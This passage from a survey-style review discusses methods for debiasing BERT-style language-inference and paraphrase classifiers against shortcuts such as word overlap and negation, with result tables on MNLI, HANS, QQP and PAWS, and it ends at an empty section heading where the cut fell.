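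Clark and colleagues' Indicator test gives an idea of how large the loss can be. On data where the added token predicted the label, the model trained with random tokens scored 7.6 points lower than the model trained normally.

Giving up the overlap shortcut in MNLI should reduce accuracy much less. The 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap heuristic make up about half a percent of the training data. If the test data is similar, even a model that got every such example wrong would lose only about half a point. Clark and colleagues' BERT lost 1.3 points with the product, so part of the loss must have another source. One possible source is the looser kinds of similarity that their bias-only model also measured.

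Another cause of lost accuracy is the smaller effective training set. In the Indicator test, learned-mixin +H almost stopped using the token, but when tested with random tokens it still scored about 2 points lower than the model trained on random tokens, probably because it had less to learn from.

On MNLI, it is hard to tell whether debiased models lose accuracy because of a weaker training signal or because they give up useful information. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, found that a product-of-experts model lost accuracy mostly on examples that the bias-only model could solve. When they added the bias-only model's predictions back at test time, MNLI accuracy returned to its ordinary level, and so did the poor HANS score. They blame the weaker training signal, but the result would look the same if the main model had only given up useful information.

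Debiasing may also waste useful examples that happen to fit the shortcut. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, compared an ordinary BERT model with bias-only models on examples that both got right. They deleted one word at a time, recorded how much the correct label's score changed, and checked whether the same words mattered to both models. They used human judgements of 1,000 examples to set the threshold for deciding that the models relied on different evidence.

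In MNLI, BERT used different evidence from a hypothesis-only model on 1,723 of 5,381 examples, or 32%. In FEVER, the share was between a third and a half, depending on the bias-only model. In one MNLI example, the bias-only model predicted a contradiction mostly from the word "never", while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis. Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that giving such examples less weight wastes training data. They didn't retrain a model with these examples at full weight, so it is unclear how much accuracy this would recover. They also point out that BERT may be using a different shortcut on these examples rather than the core feature.

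### Confidence regularization

Utama and colleagues proposed confidence regularization to avoid this loss. It lowers the main model's confidence on examples that the shortcut solves, rather than their weight, in four steps:

1. Train a bias-only model. For each training example, record β, the probability that it gives to the correct label.
2. Train an ordinary BERT model, the "teacher", on the same data. Record its probability p_k for each label *k*.
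3. Soften the teacher's probabilities, using the formula s_k = p_k^(1−β) / Σ_j p_j^(1−β).
4. Train a new BERT model to reproduce the softened probabilities instead of the original labels, and use only this model afterwards.

When β is 0, the new model's targets are the teacher's probabilities unchanged. As β approaches 1, the targets approach equal probabilities for all labels. For example, suppose the teacher's probabilities are (0.9, 0.08, 0.02). If the shortcut is misleading and β is 0.1, the targets are about (0.87, 0.10, 0.03). If the shortcut gives the correct label and β is 0.8, they are about (0.48, 0.30, 0.22).

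Over five runs, confidence regularization raised BERT's average HANS score from 61.1% to 69.1% (the abstract gives the gain as 7 points), while accuracy on the MNLI development set stayed at 84.3%. Product of experts reached 69.2% on HANS but lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set. On FEVER, confidence regularization raised accuracy on ordinary data from 85.8% to 86.4% and accuracy on the Symmetric set from 57.9% to 60.5%. Product of experts reached 61.7% on the Symmetric set, but its accuracy on ordinary data fell to 83.3%.

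Part of the HANS gain was unrelated to the shortcut. When Utama and colleagues trained the new model on the teacher's unsoftened probabilities, without any bias-only model, it already reached 64.4% on HANS.

The formula helps explain why ordinary accuracy didn't fall. Softening changes the teacher's probabilities but not their order. A model that reproduced the targets perfectly would therefore give the same answers as the teacher on data like the training data, including any the teacher got from the shortcut. The improvement on HANS has to come from how the model handles unusual inputs. The model has learned to be less confident when words overlap, so other evidence can probably outweigh the overlap more easily.

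So a model can improve on HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI. But the result is little evidence about other shortcuts, because Utama and colleagues tested each model only on challenge sets for the shortcut it targeted. A model that relies less on overlap could keep its MNLI accuracy by learning more about what the sentences mean, or by relying more on negation words, which also help on MNLI's test data. The teacher could even pass such shortcuts on, because it learned them in ordinary training and the method softens its predictions most where overlap, not negation, predicts the label.

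Confidence regularization also did worse when the shortcut was stronger. The task in Quora Question Pairs (QQP) is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Utama and colleagues found that overlap features alone solve almost 80% of the training examples. The bias-only model was more than 80% confident in the right answer on 53% of them, compared with 12% in MNLI. Most of the targets were therefore close to uniform, which gave the new model little to learn from.

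PAWS is a challenge set of question pairs that share most of their words but usually differ in meaning. One debiasing method raised accuracy on PAWS non-duplicates only from 9.8% to 19.8%, and its accuracy on duplicate pairs in the ordinary test data fell from 88.4% to 85.0%. Product of experts, another method, reached 49.9% on PAWS non-duplicates, but its accuracy on ordinary duplicates fell to 80.8%.

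### Differences between training runs

HANS scores depend heavily on chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the non-entailed lexical overlap examples in HANS, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. On examples where the hypothesis only swaps the subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

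HANS has six categories of equal size, so a standard deviation of 12 points in one of them gives the overall score a standard deviation of at least 2 points. Two runs of the same method would differ by 3 points or more over a quarter of the time, so a gain of that size from one run is weak evidence that a method works. Clark and colleagues' 6.8-point gain from reweighting, averaged over eight runs, is much too large to be luck, but their 1.6-point gain from learned-mixin could be luck.

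Losses on MNLI are easier to measure because accuracy varies little between runs. Even so, a loss of 0.7 points in a single run would be within that variation.

Not all the differences between papers are due to chance. Clark and colleagues' ordinary BERT averaged 49% on the non-entailed lexical overlap examples, far above the 28% in the 100-run experiment, so details of the training setup probably matter too. Comparing a debiased model with a baseline from the same paper is therefore safer.

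The variation may reflect two distinct kinds of solution rather than noise around one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found the runs that did well on lexical overlap in a separate basin of the loss from those that did badly. If the weights were gradually changed from one kind of solution to the other, the models in between would have a higher loss. A debiasing method could therefore raise the average by making more runs end in the better basin, without improving every run.

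Debiasing may also make results vary more between runs. Clark and colleagues suspected this of their ensemble methods. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava measured a standard deviation on HANS of 4.1 points for their product of experts, compared with 1.7 for ordinary BERT, but they ran each only three times.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also reported a gain on HANS with no drop in performance on MNLI. The method finds the three words that contribute most to an ordinary model's score for the correct label, then masks them in some examples. The more confidently a small bias-only model can predict the label from those words, the more likely the method is to mask them. An extra term in the loss penalises the main model when its predictions differ between the full and masked versions.

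BERT's MNLI accuracy stayed at 84.5%, while its HANS score rose from 62.4% to 68.6%. On QQP, ordinary accuracy fell slightly, from 91.0% to 90.7%, while accuracy on PAWS rose from 33.5% to 41.8%. Li and colleagues tested only BERT and don't report the variation between runs. The three words may be core evidence rather than shortcuts. When Li and colleagues hid them in every example, MNLI accuracy fell to 83.9% and the HANS score reached only 67.4%. This suggests that some of the hidden words were needed.

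Alavi repeated the comparison in 2026 with three runs per method and tested other ways to improve HANS scores. In one, a language model rewrote training examples in 12 ways, such as changing the word overlap or adding a negation, while keeping the correct label. DeBERTa is a newer pretrained model than BERT, and Qwen2.5-7B is a larger language model that Alavi ran once, without training it on MNLI.

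| Model | MNLI | HANS | HANS, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| BERT, product of experts | 83.3% | 69.8% | 58.5% |
| BERT, rewritten examples | 84.5% | 64.7% | 31.7% |
| DeBERTa, ordinary training | 90.2% | 77.3% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted only | 73.8% | 82.2% | 88.9% |

The product again lowered the MNLI score by 1.3 points, as it had in 2019. Rewriting left the MNLI score almost unchanged but achieved only about half of the product's gain, perhaps because at most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites were non-entailed pairs with full word overlap, the kind that BERT fails on in HANS. Switching from BERT to DeBERTa improved both the MNLI and HANS scores by more than any of the debiasing methods Alavi tried on BERT. Qwen had the best HANS score and the worst MNLI score, probably because it had learned neither the shortcuts in MNLI's training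 data nor how MNLI's annotators tended to label unclear cases.

Some losses were much larger. Ravuru and Srivastava's product of experts lowered BERT's MNLI score by at most 1.2 points, but erasing the shortcut features from BERT's internal representation lowered the score by about 15. In language models trained on human preferences, *C2PO* (2025) reports that a method called GRPO reduced bias but lowered a general capability score from about 77% to 67%.

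## Did fixing one language shortcut help with the others?

Debiasing a model against one language shortcut usually did little for the others, and in some experiments it made them worse. Most papers could not detect this because they tested each model only on the shortcut they had targeted. In 2020, Liu and colleagues ran a wider set of tests. They trained BERT on MNLI with three bias-only models:

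- For word overlap, they reused Clark and colleagues' classifier.
- For artifacts in the hypothesis, they trained RoBERTa on the hypothesis alone. It reached 60.4% on MNLI, compared with 52–55% for earlier hypothesis-only models.
- For sentence length, they trained a classifier on the lengths of the two sentences. It reached 41.3%, only 6.1 points better than always guessing the most common label.

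Pairing each bias-only model with reweighting and, separately, with the product of experts gave six debiased models. The table shows the median of three runs. "Hard SNLI" contains examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. "Surface patterns" contains about 370 MNLI examples where surface patterns point to the wrong label. "Transfer" is the average score on four other NLI datasets.

| Shortcut targeted | Method | HANS | Hard SNLI | Surface patterns | Misleading lengths | Transfer | MNLI |
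|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 63.8 | 72.2 | 73.9 | 82.2 | 58.0 | 83.5 |
| Word overlap | Reweighting | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.6 | 82.3 | 56.8 | 84.2 |
| Word overlap | Product | 71.0 | 71.4 | 70.1 | 81.7 | 56.6 | 82.8 |
| Hypothesis | Reweighting | 65.7 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 81.6 | 57.5 | 84.3 |
| Hypothesis | Product | 63.8 | 71.8 | 73.0 | 81.1 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
| Length | Reweighting | 56.9 | 72.6 | 75.2 | 82.6 | 57.9 | 80.3 |
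| Length | Product | 59.5 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 57.5 | 80.9 |

Many of these differences are small enough to be chance. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained BERT ten times and measured standard deviations of 1.5 points on HANS, 0.4 on hard SNLI, 0.3 on misleading lengths and 0.2 on MNLI. HANS scores vary this much, despite the dataset's 30,000 examples, because many examples share a template and a model tends to change its answers to them together. If the answers varied independently, the standard deviation would be below 0.3 points.

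The difference between two medians of three runs varies about as much as a single run. As a rough guide, then, differences below 3 points on HANS, 0.8 on hard SNLI, 0.7 on misleading lengths or 0.5 on MNLI could easily be chance. (Zhou and colleagues trained on SNLI and MNLI together, so the variation in Liu and colleagues' models may differ.)

By this standard, only the methods aimed at word overlap clearly worked on their own target. Targeting the hypothesis raised the hard SNLI score by 0.4 points with reweighting and lowered it by 0.4 with the product. Targeting length raised the score on examples with misleading lengths by at most 0.5. Liu and colleagues count all three as improvements, but the changes for hypothesis and length are within the noise.

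The largest side effect came from targeting length, which lowered HANS scores by 6.9 points with reweighting and 4.3 with the product. The models may have relied more on overlap, or they may have wrongly rejected more of the entailed examples. The study reports only the average over both halves of HANS, so we can't tell which. Targeting length also lowered MNLI scores by about 3 points, which is surprising for such a weak shortcut.

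Targeting overlap lowered the score on surface patterns by up to 3.8 points, or only about 14 examples. Scores also fell by 0.8 and 1.3 points on hard SNLI, a much larger test set, so there was probably some harm, though not much. The product aimed at the hypothesis may also have helped on examples where individual words mislead. It raised accuracy on about 650 of these from 65.4% to 68.9%, a gain of about 23 examples.

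None of the six models beat ordinary training on the transfer datasets. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had earlier debiased BERT on SNLI and tested it on 12 other datasets. Scores rose by 0.2 to 3.8 points on ten of them, but not on the two MNLI test sets. However, they chose the strength of debiasing separately for each dataset, using labelled examples from it, which isn't possible without knowing where a model will be used.

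### Experiments with a hidden shortcut

Real datasets contain an unknown number of shortcuts, so when a model is debiased against one, it is hard to tell what it uses instead. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei built six small tasks for *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (2023) and planted two shortcuts in each. They debiased BERT against one and treated the other as a shortcut nobody had noticed.

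Three of the tasks use pairs of number sequences, and three use pairs of sentences. In the lexical task, the model decides whether the last words of two sentences are synonyms or antonyms. Both sentences normally begin "What the group hate most is the". To create the targeted shortcut, Ravichander and colleagues replaced "hate" with "like" in some synonym pairs and with "love" in some antonym pairs. To create the hidden one, they added "What we think" or "What we believe" to the start of each sentence, using the same phrase for both sentences in synonym pairs and different phrases in antonym pairs.

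Reliance here means the probability that the model's answer agrees with the label the shortcut indicates. The two shortcuts are independent of each other and of the core feature, so a model that ignores a shortcut should score about 0.5, and one that always follows it scores 1.

Ordinary models scored between 0.85 and 0.99 for the targeted shortcut. Reweighting and the product of experts lowered this to between 0.47 and 0.50 on every task, so both methods would pass a test of that shortcut alone. The next table shows reliance on the hidden shortcut. Its last column gives the ordinary model's accuracy on examples with neither shortcut, where guessing gives about 50%.

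| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product | Confidence regularization | Accuracy without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare first numbers | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 94.5% |
| Compare sums | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 83.0% |
| Divisibility of sums | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 49.9% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 67.6% |
| Logical "and" and "or" | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 100.0% |
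| Commonsense pronouns | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 50.2% |

With reweighting and the product, reliance on the hidden shortcut rose on all six tasks. Reliance became almost total on divisibility and commonsense pronouns, which BERT had not learned at all, and on synonyms, which BERT had learned poorly. It rose only slightly on the easiest number task. The largest gain in accuracy on examples without shortcuts was only 2.5 points, from the product on the synonym task.

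Ravichander and colleagues write that reliance on the hidden shortcut rose consistently, but with confidence regularization it rose on three tasks and fell on three. That method was also less effective against the targeted shortcut, with a score of 0.68 on commonsense pronouns. The study measures reliance on each shortcut separately, without combining the results into an overall score. It proposes the six tasks and this measure as a framework that other researchers can use to test new methods.

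In a second experiment with only the targeted shortcut present, reweighting raised accuracy on the easiest number task from 86.7% to 95.5%, but no method got much above 50% on the divisibility or commonsense pronoun tasks. Debiasing can therefore help only if the model is already able to learn the task.

As Ravichander and colleagues added more wrong labels to the synonym task, models trained with reweighting or the product relied more on the hidden shortcut. Deleting the examples that contained the targeted shortcut led to the most reliance on the hidden one.

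These effects are much larger than those on MNLI, probably because the planted shortcuts are strong and the training sets are small. The commonsense task has only 2,080 training examples. DeBERTa-large, a newer model, had much the same problem as BERT on the three language tasks.

### Targeting several shortcuts together

One possible remedy is to target all the known shortcuts at once. Liu and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

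- multiplying the three reweighting weights for each example
- multiplying the main model's probabilities by those of all three bias-only models during training
- training three models with reweighting, one per shortcut, and combining their predictions afterwards

| Method | HANS | Hard SNLI | Surface patterns | Misleading lengths | Transfer | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.8 | 72.2 | 73.9 | 82.2 | 58.0 | 83.5 |
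| Multiplied weights | 54.6 | 71.9 | 71.7 | 82.6 | 57.1 | 84.0 |
| Product with all three | 61.5 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 79.9 | 55.9 | 81.2 |
| Three models combined | 72.5 | 72.6 | 73.9 | 83.1 | 58.1 | 84.5 |

Multiplying the weights gave the lowest HANS score of any debiased model in the study. One possible reason is that an example gets a low weight if any one shortcut predicts its label, even if the example is useful evidence against another shortcut. For a non-entailed pair with full word overlap, the overlap model might give the correct label a probability of 0.1, so reweighting for overlap alone would give the pair a weight of 0.9. But if the hypothesis-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 and the length model gives it one third, the combined weight is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.67, or about 0.03. The main model then learns almost nothing from a pair that could have reduced its reliance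 on overlap.

The product with all three can instead count the same evidence more than once. For example, a hypothesis-only model can also pick up on the length of the hypothesis. Suppose three bias-only models all give the probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) because of the same feature. Their product gives the first label 0.93, which greatly overstates the evidence. If the true probabilities are also (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the ideal main model gives that label only about 5%, so it predicts against the shortcut.

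The study's best result came from combining three separately trained models. The ensemble scored 72.5% on HANS, higher than any of the three models alone, and its transfer score stayed level. But its scores on hard SNLI and surface patterns hardly changed, so it mainly kept the gain on overlap without the side effects. It also has to run three models for every prediction.

Liu and colleagues did not test an ensemble of three ordinary BERT models, so part of the gain may come from ensembling itself. The closest comparison in the study suggests that ensembling alone doesn't always help on HANS. An ensemble of three RoBERTa-large models trained on four datasets scored 77.5%, while a single one scored 79.6%.

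Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had more success with a joint product that targeted hypothesis artifacts and word overlap but not length. Accuracy rose from 77.6% to 78.6% on the hard examples in MNLI and from 61.9% to 68.0% on HANS, while ordinary accuracy stayed within 0.2 points. Their joint focal loss, which averages the bias-only models' probabilities instead of multiplying them, did about as well. When they targeted hypothesis artifacts alone, accuracy on HANS fell slightly, to 60.4%, so the gain on overlap came from targeting overlap. Liu and colleagues' joint product may have failed because it included length, which lowered accuracy on HANS even when targeted alone.

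Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, argued that different shortcuts need bias-only models of different sizes. They tried several sizes for each shortcut, kept the one that gave the best result on that shortcut's challenge set, and combined the chosen models in one product. For MNLI, they targeted full word overlap, hypotheses that are subsequences of the premise, and negation words in the hypothesis.

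The combined product raised HANS accuracy from 63.1% to 70.6% but lowered MNLI accuracy from 83.8% to 81.5%. In the same comparison, the more elaborate product had no advantage over confidence regularization, which reached 70.5% on HANS and 84.7% on MNLI. HANS also can't be used to test whether the product fixed the negation shortcut, because none of its hypotheses contain negation words.

Negation seems to have been hard to fix even on its own. On examples where a negation word points to the wrong label, the ordinary model scored 77.2%. The best debiased model scored 77.7%, and the one debiased using a BERT-base bias-only model scored 60.8%. Targeting negation with a very small BERT also lowered the HANS score to 59.9%, but ordinary training varied by 3.1 points between runs, so the drop may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues leave handling conflicts between shortcuts to future work.

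### Larger models and more varied data

Better pretraining helped on more of the tests than debiasing did. The next table compares Liu and colleagues' best debiased system with models that had no debiasing. All of them trained on MNLI alone except the one marked "four datasets", which also trained on three others: SNLI, one adapted from other language tasks, and one that people wrote to fool existing models.

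| Model | HANS | Hard SNLI | Surface patterns | Transfer | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 63.8 | 72.2 | 73.9 | 58.0 | 83.5 |
| BERT-base, three debiased models combined | 72.5 | 72.6 | 73.9 | 58.1 | 84.5 |
| BERT-large | 70.4 | 74.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 | 85.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 72.0 | 76.6 | 80.9 | 62.0 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-base, four datasets | 77.0 | 82.6 | 81.7 | 63.4 | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 80.0 | 80.0 | 79.2 | 66.1 | 89.9 |

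RoBERTa-base has the same architecture as BERT-base but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. It matched the debiased ensemble on HANS and did better on everything else. Training it on four datasets instead of one added another 5 points on HANS. The gain on hard SNLI is less impressive, because SNLI was one of the added datasets.

Automatic changes to the training data had smaller effects. Liu and colleagues doubled BERT's training set in two separate experiments. Adding paraphrased hypotheses raised BERT's accuracy on HANS to 66.5%, while adding pairs with the premise and hypothesis swapped left it at 63.5%. Swapping raised the average over all the challenge sets from 72.4% to 73.6%, but a stronger model had labeled many of the swapped pairs, so BERT may have learned partly from that model.

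In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) suspected that pretraining helps because pretrained models learn more from the few training examples that contradict a shortcut. In MNLI, they counted 727 non-entailed examples whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, presumably by a stricter rule.) When Tu and colleagues removed enough of the non-entailed examples with the most word overlap, most pretrained models did no better than guessing on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples had no such effect.

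These rare examples also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MNLI stopped improving after about three passes through the data, but its HANS score kept rising until about the tenth. This may explain some of the differences between papers' baselines. Stopping training when ordinary accuracy levels off can also leave a model more reliant on overlap than it needs to be.

Pretraining helped much less with paraphrases. Tu and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 62.5% with BERT-base to 77.1% with RoBERTa-large on HANS, but only from 36.1% to 39.5% on PAWS, the paraphrase challenge set. QQP, the training set for that task, has only 247 examples like those in PAWS, and PAWS sentences are longer and more complex than those in HANS.

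Training BERT on related tasks alongside QQP raised its PAWS score to 45.9% without lowering its QQP accuracy. Most of this gain disappeared when Tu and colleagues removed 228 QQP examples that contradicted the shortcut. The extra tasks helped BERT learn from those examples but could not replace them. The same approach raised BERT's HANS score to 68.2% but did not help RoBERTa.

Larger language models still use several of these shortcuts. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested a range of models on six types of shortcut, including overlap, negation and writing style, and found that the models often relied on them. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt was not enough to prevent this, though asking for step-by-step reasoning looked more promising.

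Varied training data remains a strong alternative to debiasing. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) correct a trained model's predictions without changing the model. A second model rewrites each input into versions with different values of the shortcut, and the method averages the trained model's predictions over these versions. It performed almost as well as models fine-tuned on data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label.

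## Does it help to leave the shortcut unnamed?

Most of the methods so far need someone to name the shortcut first, so they can't target one that nobody has noticed. From 2020, several groups tried to remove this requirement by replacing the handmade bias-only model with a weak learner, an ordinary model restricted so that it learns mainly the easiest patterns in the data. Its mistakes then determine which examples the main model concentrates on. These methods gained about as much on HANS as methods aimed at word overlap, but most of them lost more accuracy on MNLI. They also assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than the core feature, which isn't always true.

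### Four ways to restrict the learner

Sanh and colleagues restricted the size of their weak learner. They used TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million in BERT-base. After training on all of MNLI, it scored 67% on that dataset. On HANS, it scored 99.8% on the entailed half and 0.4% on the non-entailed half, so it almost always followed word overlap.

They also sorted 1,000 training examples on which TinyBERT was confidently wrong. It had predicted "contradiction" for 46% of them, nearly all with a negation word in the hypothesis, and "entailment" for 51%, mostly with high word overlap. TinyBERT had therefore found the two best-known shortcuts in MNLI without any guidance. Sanh and colleagues then trained BERT in a product of experts with TinyBERT. In a second version, they added some of the ordinary loss, so that BERT would keep learning from examples that TinyBERT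 already got right:

L = L_product + 0.3 L_ordinary

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, instead restricted the data by training BERT itself on only 2,000 MNLI examples, for three passes. They then used its predictions on the rest of the training set. An earlier test had suggested this would work. When they added an artificial cue to 30% of MNLI's examples, BERT soon scored about 100% on test examples where the cue was right and almost 0% where it was wrong.

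The weak learner's probabilities *b* can be used in reweighting, the product of experts or confidence regularization. But a weak learner may pick up several shortcuts, which leaves fewer examples at full weight. Utama and colleagues therefore also tried annealing, which gradually flattens *b* during training:

b_k ← b_k^α / Σ_j b_j^α

Here, α falls from 1 to 0.8. If it fell to 0, *b* would end up uniform and the model would end up training as usual. With reweighting on QQP, lowering α to 0 brought the model's PAWS scores back down to those of ordinary BERT.

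Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, changed the loss. They trained two networks side by side and made the first one rely on easy patterns by giving it the loss

(1 − b_y^q) / q

where b_y is its probability for the correct label and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. This multiplies the ordinary gradient by b_y^q. If *q* is 0.7, an example that the network already gets right with 90% confidence keeps 93% of its gradient, while one with a probability of 0.1 keeps only 20%. The second network, which is the main model, has the ordinary loss with the weight

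w = log b_y / (log b_y + log p_y)

where p_y is its own probability for the correct label. If p_y is 0.5, the weight is 0.13 when b_y is 0.9 and 0.77 when b_y is 0.1.

The special loss was essential. In one training set of coloured digits, the colour matched the digit in 99% of images. On a test set where colour and digit were unrelated, the method raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0%. When the first network used the ordinary loss, accuracy was 49.9%, probably because that network had also learned part of the real task.

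Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used the errors of a first training run. They train a model normally for a limited number of passes, collect the training examples that it gets wrong in an error set *E*, and train a second model that counts each of those examples λ times:

L = λ Σ_{i in E} ℓ_i + Σ_{i not in E} ℓ_i

where ℓ_i is the ordinary loss on example *i*. The first run has to be short, because a model trained for long enough could fit every example and leave the error set empty.

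### Results on language inference

The table compares the first two methods with models debiased against word overlap. HANS scores are averages over both halves. The two TinyBERT rows have a slightly different baseline, which scores 62.4% on HANS.

| Bias-only model | Training method | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| Overlap features | Reweighting | 83.5% | 69.2% |
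| Overlap features | Product | 83.0% | 67.9% |
| BERT, 2,000 examples | Reweighting | 81.4% | 68.6% |
| BERT, 2,000 examples, annealed | Reweighting | 82.3% | 69.7% |
| BERT, 2,000 examples | Product | 80.7% | 68.5% |
| BERT, 2,000 examples, annealed | Product | 81.9% | 66.8% |
| BERT, 2,000 examples | Confidence regularization | 83.9% | 67.7% |
| TinyBERT | Product | 81.4% | 68.8% |
| TinyBERT | Product plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 67.9% |

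Leaving the shortcut unnamed made little difference on HANS. With plain reweighting or plain product of experts, it lowered MNLI accuracy by about two points more than naming the shortcut did. Annealing and adding the ordinary loss recovered part of that accuracy.

The losses were larger on QQP. Reweighting with the weak learner raised the F1 score on PAWS non-duplicates from 17.6 to 69.9, compared with 51.2 when targeting overlap. But it lowered the score on ordinary duplicates from 87.9 to 75.7, while targeting overlap lowered it only to 85.5. The score on PAWS duplicates fell too. A model that had simply become less likely to label any two questions as duplicates would show the same pattern.

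TinyBERT relied on negation as well as overlap, so the main model should also have improved on MNLI's hard examples, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Accuracy on those examples fell from 77.0% to 76.5% with the plain product and rose to 77.6% with the added ordinary loss, both small changes compared with the gain on HANS.

Utama and colleagues tested their models on four other NLI datasets. Confidence regularization with the weak learner improved accuracy on all four, by 1.1 points on average. Targeting overlap improved it on two and lowered it on two, for an average gain of 0.4 points. This is some evidence that leaving the shortcut unnamed does less harm on other datasets, but the differences are small.

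Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues ran the other two methods on MNLI, with examples divided into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. Ordinary training does worst on neutral examples with a negation word. Group DRO, the last method in the table, minimizes the loss on the worst group and can only be used when the group of every training example is known.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
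|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.4% | 67.9% |
| Learning from Failure | 80.8% | 70.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 78.6% | 72.6% |
| Group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by 4.7 points but lowered average accuracy by 3.8. Group DRO, which uses group labels in training, raised worst-group accuracy by twice as much and lowered average accuracy by only one point.

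### Are shortcuts easier to learn?

All four methods depend on a restricted or briefly trained model learning the shortcut before the core feature. Nam and colleagues tested this with coloured digits by swapping which attribute was the shortcut. When the task was to name the digit and colour was the shortcut, accuracy on balanced test images was 50.3%, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. When the task was to name the colour and the digit was the shortcut, accuracy was almost 100% whether or not the training data was biased. The networks did not rely on a strong correlation when the core feature was easier to learn. Nam and colleagues call such a correlation "benign", and one that lowers accuracy "malignant". In the malignant case, the training loss on examples that fit the shortcut fell quickly, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first.

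*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) still builds on this idea. It proves, for a simplified model of a neural network, that the shortcut is learned faster than the core feature early in training when the shortcut is both frequent in the data and stronger than the core feature.

A shortcut can do harm even when it is only slightly easier to learn than the core feature, or about equally easy, but the weak learner may then miss it. *Complexity Matters* (2024) argues that methods such as Just Train Twice need a point in training when the model relies much more on the shortcut than on the core feature. When the shortcut isn't trivial to learn, there may be no such point, and the methods struggle to pick out the examples that contradict the shortcut.

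Just Train Twice's error set singles out the worst group much better on Waterbirds, where the background is an easy shortcut, than on MNLI. On Waterbirds, the worst group makes up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the error set. On MNLI, it makes up 1.0% of the data and only 2.2% of the error set. Based on the reported figures, the error set contains about 30% of all training examples on MNLI, compared with about 5% on Waterbirds. So on MNLI, the method mostly gives extra weight to examples that are hard for other reasons.

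Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) found in *Looking at the Overlooked* that NLI models also strongly favour non-entailment when the two sentences share few words. Debiasing methods that had done well on challenge sets were generally ineffective against this bias. TinyBERT's confident errors also show little sign of it. If TinyBERT had relied on low overlap, many of those errors should have been entailed pairs that it rejected. But about 94% were either wrong predictions of entailment or wrong predictions of contradiction with a negation word present.

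The opposite mistake is to treat an example as biased because it is easy. A weak learner can get an example right by using a shortcut or because the core feature is obvious, and its confidence doesn't distinguish the two. Amirkhani and Pilehvar found a mismatch between the evidence used by BERT and by hypothesis-only classifiers. The mismatch also appeared with small-capacity models, so weak learners have this problem too.

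Results on question answering suggest that leaving the shortcut unnamed can hurt performance. On SQuAD, the plain product with TinyBERT lowered BERT's F1 score from 88.7 to 83.1 and raised it on adversarial passages only from 54.0 to 54.9. Adding the ordinary loss raised the two scores to 86.5 and 56.8. Sanh and colleagues suspect that some of what TinyBERT had learned was useful, so training BERT to avoid all of it hurt BERT's performance.

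### How weak should the weak learner be?

A stronger weak learner solves more examples through the core feature, so the main model has less left to learn. Sanh and colleagues tried weak learners with between 4 million and 41 million parameters. As the weak learner grew, the main model did better on the non-entailed half of HANS, while its MNLI score fell slightly at first and then sharply. With the largest weak learner, the main model scored 97% on the non-entailed half of HANS, 3% on the entailed half and 28% on MNLI, which is worse than guessing.

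This may be because models are often overconfident on their own training data. When a bias-only model is overconfident, it pushes the main model towards labels to which it gave a low probability. If the bias-only model is good at the task, most of those labels are wrong.

Limiting the data avoids part of this problem, because the weak learner makes predictions for examples it hasn't seen. Results were also fairly stable across ten weak learners that Utama and colleagues trained on different random samples. The learners scored 79–85% on the MNLI examples that overlap features solve and 56–59% on the others, although one run failed to learn anything and was discarded. Since 56–59% is far above chance, the weak learners had learned more than overlap, either other shortcuts or part of the task.

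### How tuning brings the shortcut back

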